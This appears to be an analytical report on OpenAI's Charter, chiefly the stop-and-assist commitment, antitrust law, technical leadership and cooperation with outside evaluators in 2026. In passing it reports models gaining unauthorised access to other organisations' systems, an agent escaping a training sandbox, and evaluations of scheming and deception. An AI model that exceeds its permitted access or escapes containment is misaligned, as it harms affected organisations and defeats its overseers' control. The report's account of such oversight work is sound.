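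Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the change, believes it signals that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of safety. He also expects that holding the two boards accountable for safety will be hard when neither organisation's mission mentions it. OpenAI says that it changed the wording but not the goal, and that it planned to pursue the goal mainly by trying to build safe AGI.

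The removal of "safely" is weak evidence about profits, because OpenAI wrote the replacement sentence in 2018, before it had investors. The same edit also removed "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which supports Ebrahim's argument better. His point about accountability is stronger, because directors who may consider only the mission on safety questions must infer that an unsafe AGI would not benefit humanity. The Charter makes this explicit by committing OpenAI to attempt "safe and beneficial AGI" and to do the research that would make it safe.

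### Which project would qualify

OpenAI says it made the stop-and-assist commitment because it fears "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If two laboratories are both months from AGI, each has a reason to skip a test, because the delay might let the other build it first. If one withdraws, the other has time to run the test. Not For Private Gain's open letter quotes Brockman's statement of the underlying idea, "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". OpenAI's leaders still worry about racing. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has understood the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

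A project has to be both "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" to qualify. A military laboratory with excellent security that planned to give its government permanent dominance would be safety-conscious but not value-aligned. A charity that wanted AGI to benefit everyone but skipped its safety tests would be value-aligned but not safety-conscious. The Charter doesn't specify whose values count. The mission is the obvious standard, so a project should qualify if it aims to make AGI benefit all of humanity, even if it disagrees with OpenAI about prices, politics or open publication.

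OpenAI made the promise, so by default it judges whether a rival qualifies, and it has a strong interest in finding that none does. Even the nonprofit has a financial reason to keep competing. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the nonprofit's warrant, which depends on a steep rise in the share price, encourages it to favour speed over caution. One way to limit the bias is to hold rivals to no higher standard than OpenAI itself meets. For example, Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's in the Hugging Face incident, have gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so OpenAI could hardly disqualify Anthropic for that alone.

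By this standard Anthropic is a plausible candidate. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) also reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are modest, but they are better evidence than a statement of values because Anthropic gives up development time to make them.

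### Close to AGI, and before OpenAI

The project must also come "close to building AGI before we do". This could mean that the rival gets close before OpenAI gets close, or that the rival is close to beating OpenAI to AGI. The difference matters in a tight race. If a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has 55%, OpenAI could say on the first reading that it was close too, and keep competing. But the commitment is meant to prevent a tight race, so the second reading makes more sense.

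The promise applies before anyone has built AGI. A gentic.news summary wrongly describes it as a promise to help a competitor that "achieved" safe AGI first, but stepping aside at that point would be far too late to prevent a race.

OpenAI says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Someone has to estimate that chance, but a rival may keep its most important results secret. It might exaggerate its progress to attract investors or to persuade OpenAI to stop competing. "Success" is also ambiguous. It most naturally means building AGI, but it could mean building AGI safely. In that case, a reckless project would become less likely to meet the trigger as it got closer to building AGI.

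The trigger also applies to each project separately. Suppose three rivals each have an independent 30% chance of building AGI within two years. None passes 50%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). AGI would probably arrive within two years without OpenAI ever having had to stop competing. There would also be about a 22% chance that two or more rivals succeed in that time, which is the sort of race the Charter warns about.

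The 66% figure assumes that each laboratory's chance of success is independent of the others'. But the leading laboratories use similar methods and buy similar chips, so a breakthrough or a shortage would probably affect all of them. If they all succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success would be 30%, and with a weaker link it would fall between 30% and 66%. A crowded field can therefore be much more likely to produce AGI than any single project in it, although assuming independence probably overstates the difference.

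A stricter definition of AGI postpones the trigger. Suppose a forecaster gives a rival an even chance of outperforming people at most computer work by the end of 2029, and at most paid work, including hands-on work, by the end of 2035. The rival reaches the two-year trigger at the end of 2027 if computer work is enough for AGI, but not until the end of 2033 if hands-on work counts too. The forecast is the same in both cases, but the stricter definition lets OpenAI compete for six more years. For most of that time the rival might have systems better than people at AI research, so the competition could be decided before OpenAI had any duty to stop competing.

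### What OpenAI would have to do

"Stop competing" must at least mean that OpenAI stops trying to reach AGI first, so it would have to give up training models meant to overtake the rival's. It is less clear whether it would also have to close ChatGPT. Selling an existing model does little to speed up the race, but a price war could deprive the rival of the money it needs for careful testing. The purpose of the promise suggests judging each activity by whether it pushes the rival to hurry.

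"Assisting" could involve lending staff, sharing safety methods or handing over computing power, which might be the most valuable of the three. In April 2026 OpenAI told investors that its early spending on computing capacity gave it a key advantage over Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). But if OpenAI gave Anthropic some of that capacity and Anthropic used it to train faster, AGI would arrive sooner and there might be no more time for safety than before. Help with testing and security fits the commitment better.

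The promise is also in tension with the benefits principle, under which OpenAI must avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". If the two strongest laboratories combined, the race would slow, but fewer people would control the result. In October 2026 Altman described to employees three proposals for developing AI safely. One is an extreme version of this outcome, in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs" (the chips on which AI runs), according to the headline of The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. A project that planned to keep that kind of power for itself would not be value-aligned, so OpenAI can follow both principles if it makes its help conditional on outside checks.

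The commitment leaves OpenAI considerable discretion over terms and timing. OpenAI will "work out specifics in case-by-case agreements", and the two-year trigger is only what a typical condition "might be". OpenAI would not break its promise if it were still competing on the day a forecast reached 51%. It could also act earlier, for instance if three rivals at 30% each were racing one another. But "we commit" still binds OpenAI to stop competing and start assisting. If a suitable rival clearly passed the suggested trigger and OpenAI neither opened talks nor explained why a different condition was appropriate, it would be breaking the promise. If a rival refused help, OpenAI would no longer have to assist it, but could still stop competing.

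### Whether OpenAI has ever had to act on it

OpenAI has not publicly invoked the commitment. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when the directors who had just removed Altman discussed a merger with Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, then a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, later testified in a deposition for *Musk v. Altman* that the proposal would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. The talks soon ended. The merger might have had much the same effect as ceasing to compete with Anthropic and assisting it, but the board was dealing with a leadership crisis and did not announce that Anthropic was close to AGI.

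There is a serious argument that Anthropic has since met the trigger. Brockman believes that OpenAI reached AGI with Astra, and by that standard any laboratory with comparable models must be at least close. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and one of the company's mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Landymore reports that Amodei, in an essay at the end of that month, raised the concern that AI was close to being able to build better versions of itself without people.

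But if Astra is AGI, OpenAI got there first, and no rival can now do so "before we do". If the Charter's own definition applies, the argument needs evidence about most economically valuable work, and a proof in number theory is little evidence about nursing or construction. It is then uncertain whether Anthropic has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI does have to use the same definition throughout. It cannot count Astra as AGI when it claims to have won and then require Claude to outperform plumbers before OpenAI will consider helping Anthropic.

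### The antitrust problem

A promise to stop competing raises a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, but it does not prevent a company from deciding alone to slow down or leave a market. OpenAI made its promise alone, but the "case-by-case agreements" putting it into effect would be contracts between competitors.

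A good motive may not make such a contract legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because, under the law, competition is presumed to be beneficial and competitors may not decide otherwise. OpenAI's argument that a race to AGI would be unsafe has a similar form, though the danger is much greater.

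Consumers are now testing a related argument in court. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products and want an injunction and triple damages. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and its policy chief then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several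 weeks. The plaintiffs cite this sequence as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

Agreeing publicly with a rival's essay is not necessarily a contract, and the companies could argue that each decided for itself. OpenAI would find that harder to argue under the stop-and-assist commitment, because it would be signing terms with a named competitor. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* that the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow its own work for safety. Anthropic did this with its six-week delay. Antitrust law could therefore be a good reason for OpenAI to seek a waiver before it helps a rival, but it is not a good reason to keep racing.

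### The 2026 principles and the missing commitment

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI published on 26 April 2026, sets out five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not include the stop-and-assist commitment, but OpenAI published it on a separate page and left the Charter up. The Charter page still contained the commitment in late June, and in September Not For Private Gain still treated it as a current promise. Several commentators concluded that OpenAI had abandoned the commitment, and *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* reported that the clause "is gone", which is wrong about the Charter.

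OpenAI's emphasis has changed, as the commentators say. The essay *Their principles* counts 12 uses of "AGI" in the Charter and two in the new text. The new text has several sentences beginning "we will", so a comparison on index.vn goes too far in finding that OpenAI has moved from making its own commitments to making suggestions for the whole industry. But none of those sentences obliges OpenAI to give way to a rival. In June, OpenAI's public policy agenda named the five new principles as the ones that guide its work.

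The closest replacement is in the resilience principle. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is weaker than the Charter because it is a prediction that doesn't specify when it would apply, and it doesn't require OpenAI to stop competing. But it is also broader, because it could apply when OpenAI is in the lead or when three rivals each have a 30% chance of success, and it allows for a pause, which the Charter does not mention. OpenAI could follow both texts.

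If OpenAI regards the old commitment as obsolete, its new principles require it to be open about that, because under the principle of adaptability Altman promises transparency about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". The new text never mentions the Charter, so it neither withdraws the commitment nor explains why it is missing.

OpenAI's latest statement on safety, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), goes further in calling for restraint. In it, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may surpass people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in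 Control*, quotes them as saying that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is fair as long as OpenAI doesn't put a number on any of the limits, but requiring proof of safeguards would restrain a developer even without a fixed ceiling.

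The post proposes shared standards under which every laboratory would slow down at the same thresholds, whereas the Charter would have OpenAI stop competing with one of them. The post also praises commercial competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI may now think that several restrained competitors are safer than one leading project, which would be a reasonable argument for revising the Charter, but OpenAI has not made that argument.

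In September Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use its then-upcoming first annual report on the mission to confirm that it still stands by the stop-and-assist commitment and to describe its preparations. OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly. A useful answer would specify who assesses rivals' progress, which definition of AGI they use, and whether OpenAI has sought the antitrust waiver it might need.

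## Technical leadership and cooperation

In the Charter's third principle, technical leadership, OpenAI argues that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective at addressing AGI's impact on society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would be "insufficient". Similarly, a proposal to limit AI carries more weight when it comes from a laboratory whose own models would be subject to the limits.

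"Must" is the strongest verb in the four principles, but here it expresses what OpenAI thinks is necessary, as in "to catch the train, you must leave now". The promise comes from the line introducing all four principles, which begins "we commit". The leadership principle therefore commits OpenAI to having leading models on the factual premise that a laboratory without them can do little about AGI's effects, and the commitment has no purpose if that premise is false.

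OpenAI's reason, that advocacy alone would be insufficient, doesn't fully support the premise that it must be on the cutting edge. Advocacy alone might fail because it needs a law behind it, not because the advocates lack a frontier model. "On the cutting edge" also doesn't mean first, so a laboratory a few months behind the leader could reasonably say it met that description.

### Whether influence requires leading

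OpenAI's leaders have made the main case for the premise. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence. They argued that the cost of building it falls each year, more groups are trying, and stopping them all would take something like a global surveillance regime. If someone will build it anyway, a careful laboratory may do more good by building it too than by staying out. In November 2026 Altman and Brockman still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", in a post that also proposed limits.

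A laboratory that builds leading models also has access to them that outsiders lack. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, could read the unedited reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its evaluation, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. OpenAI's own safety researchers can study a model while it is still in training.

Technical leadership also gives a laboratory credibility, because it has training runs of its own to pause, while a policy institute can only recommend a pause. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that in September 2026 it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox. A leading laboratory also gets a say in standards. In an address to the UN Security Council that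 month, Altman urged countries to adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

Every laboratory can use this argument. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each believe that they must be on the cutting edge to do any good, each has to keep up with whichever is moving fastest, which leads to the race that OpenAI warns about in the safety principle. OpenAI partly concedes this when it argues, as Constantin reports, that cautious laboratories would be left behind without shared rules. Many of the people doing the work are worried too. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development.

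There is also evidence that organisations without frontier models can have influence. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained binding terms from OpenAI. A METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But evaluators like METR depend on laboratories for access, so the evidence supports a weaker premise than OpenAI's. Some careful developer probably needs to be at the frontier and share what it learns there, but that developer need not be OpenAI.

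### Leading and stopping

OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a suitable project that comes close to building AGI before it does. Suppose it did so, stopped training new models and lent its staff to that project. A year later, its best model would be well behind. One could argue that OpenAI had then broken the leadership principle, because its "must" has no exception and OpenAI commits to all four principles in the same words. OpenAI lists safety before leadership but doesn't rank the principles or say that the order matters.

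The alternative is to treat technical leadership as a means, to be given up when it no longer serves its purpose. The Charter's sentence on leadership opens with that purpose, "To be effective at addressing AGI's impact on society". When a careful rival is close to AGI, helping that rival may be the most effective thing OpenAI can do, and the mission sentence already counts helping others as success. The promise to stop competing is also more specific than the commitment to lead. It tells OpenAI what to do in one situation, and people usually read a specific rule as an exception to a general one. If the commitment to lead took priority, the promise could never apply, since stopping always means giving up some technical lead.

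Treating leadership as a means fits the Charter's text better. OpenAI would even keep some technical leadership after it stopped competing, because its researchers would be working inside the rival's project, close to the cutting edge. In practice, though, the leadership principle has more influence than the promise to stop. It applies every day, while the promise applies only after OpenAI decides that a rival qualifies and is close enough, so a company that sincerely accepts both could still spend years racing.

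### Products and "directly aligned" areas

In the second sentence of the leadership principle, OpenAI predicts that AI will have broad effects on society before AGI and says it will "strive to lead" in areas "directly aligned with our mission and expertise". The word "strive" commits OpenAI only to making an effort. The commitment covers only those areas, but OpenAI doesn't promise to stay out of others.

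OpenAI has the expertise to make a short-video app, and the advertising revenue could pay for safety research. But that would be an indirect link to the mission, and OpenAI wrote "directly". If indirect links counted, any profitable business would qualify and the word would be redundant. The app wouldn't break the Charter, but OpenAI couldn't cite this sentence to defend it. A tutoring service that brought good teaching to people who can't afford it would have a much better claim to be directly linked to the mission.

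OpenAI's newer principles make consumer products easier to justify. Under "empowerment", Altman writes that "we need to build products" that let people explore what AI can do, and that users should be able to accomplish increasingly valuable tasks. If the mission includes giving everyone capable AI, ChatGPT directly serves it. But a mass-market product may or may not help OpenAI stay at the frontier, because a billion users bring in revenue and also use computing power that researchers could have had. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman discussed whether having that many users is a disadvantage.

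### What OpenAI promised to share

The fourth principle, cooperative orientation, contains three promises of different strength. OpenAI "will actively cooperate" with other research and policy institutions. "Actively" implies some initiative, but OpenAI could keep this promise with a handful of serious partnerships. It will also "seek to create" a global community to address AGI's challenges, which promises only an attempt. The third promise has the firmest wording: OpenAI is "committed to providing public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI". In economics, a public good is something that anyone can use without leaving less for others, such as a published safety test.

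OpenAI wrote that its public goods "today" include "publishing most of our AI research", which describes 2018, though people often remember it as a promise. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing and make sharing safety, policy and standards research more important. Withholding the design of a new model therefore breaks no promise, but withholding a method for detecting deceptive models might, since OpenAI said sharing that kind of research would matter more. It would also be hard to reconcile with the commitment to get the AI community to adopt safety research.

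Sutskever had made a similar forecast in 2016, when he wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup", according to *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024). The Charter is more specific than the email about why publishing would decline. It mentions safety and security but not competition, so it does not support keeping results secret to stay ahead of rivals.

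### From GPT-2 to open weights

The forecast began to come true within a year. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs, but at first released only a small version because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. Altman now calls this "a misplaced worry", though he credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them. The delay doesn't become a breach of the Charter because the worry proved wrong. OpenAI gave a safety reason for it, and other researchers had to wait about nine months for the full model.

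GPT-4 is harder to judge because OpenAI cited competition as well as safety when it withheld information about the model. Its technical report of March 2023 gave no details of the model's size, architecture, training data or computing power. OpenAI hadn't promised to publish those details, so it broke no commitment. But the Charter doesn't include competition among its reasons for publishing less, and outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy competition explains. OpenAI became more open in another way at the same time. It says it began to support independent evaluations of early versions of its models before release, and by GPT-5 these covered subjects such as scheming and offensive hacking.

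In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Open weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, published so that anyone can download, run and alter it. They are close to a pure public good, although they don't reveal the training data. Publishing them is also risky, because OpenAI can't withdraw a model that people have already copied. OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous the models could become if someone retrained them to do harm, and asked METR to review its method. The model card, published with the models, lists which outside recommendations OpenAI adopted and why. METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI had asked it to delete a comparison with an unpublished draft, but said that its conclusions had not changed. This is the kind of sharing the Charter leads one to expect, although OpenAI kept some control over what its reviewers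 could publish.

### The mathematics releases

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from Astra, then still in development. Within days mathematicians complained that two of the best results used earlier ideas without proper credit. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University recognised an argument from his own 2016 paper in a proof about packing balls in high-dimensional space, and spoke of "research misconduct". Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give credit, and blamed the publicity, in which OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade. OpenAI corrected that wording and told Scientific American (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*) that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

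OpenAI changed its approach after that. It consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, and on 6 October published 722 papers written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that these formed 372 groups of results, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Without the number of attempts, a list of successes would make the model look more reliable than it is. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI also offered computer-checkable versions of many proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and an estimate that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

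Researchers objected that the model remained closed. They can check a proof without it, but they can't investigate how it found the proof or try it on problems of their own. OpenAI said in its announcement that it was working to release the model responsibly. Caution doesn't explain other problems as easily. OpenAI had to correct or withdraw some of the papers, according to The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), and mathematicians worried about the effect on peer review and graduate students. For its next results, on 26 October, OpenAI recruited outside experts to organise groups that would work through them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data".

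Theorems are public goods, but most do little to help society "navigate the path to AGI". The releases fit the Charter better as information about the model, because they let people outside OpenAI see what an unreleased system could do, early enough for at least one profession to start preparing.

### Outside assessors and shared standards

The outside assessors OpenAI admitted under a pilot in November 2026 are a more direct test of the cooperation principle. In September Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce, another research group, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly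 for OpenAI's researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

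The publication terms are better than those for METR's earlier evaluation. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. The programme also falls short of what GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends, which is continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least quarterly.

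Mowshowitz is right about the pledge, but OpenAI promised less in the Charter, which commits it to cooperate actively. Giving four outside groups access to unreleased models and training records is active cooperation. The pilot would start to look like a breach of the Charter if OpenAI used its control over confidential material to suppress the safety findings.

OpenAI's work on standards also counts as cooperation. In November 2025 OpenAI said that frontier laboratories should agree on safety principles and share safety research. In September 2026 its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. Two months later Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits based on a measure called perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

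Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, which falls to 5 if the probability rises to one in five. OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". The score depends on the test text, so laboratories would need to agree on a test and keep it out of their training data. Two models with the same score could also differ greatly in what they can do with tools and time to reason.

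The proposal leaves the first limit open. As Constantin points out, it also doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Until it does, compliance would be voluntary. But Pachocki also published the scores of OpenAI's own models, which is the kind of standards research OpenAI said in 2018 it would increasingly need to share. Mowshowitz called the release "an excellent sign".
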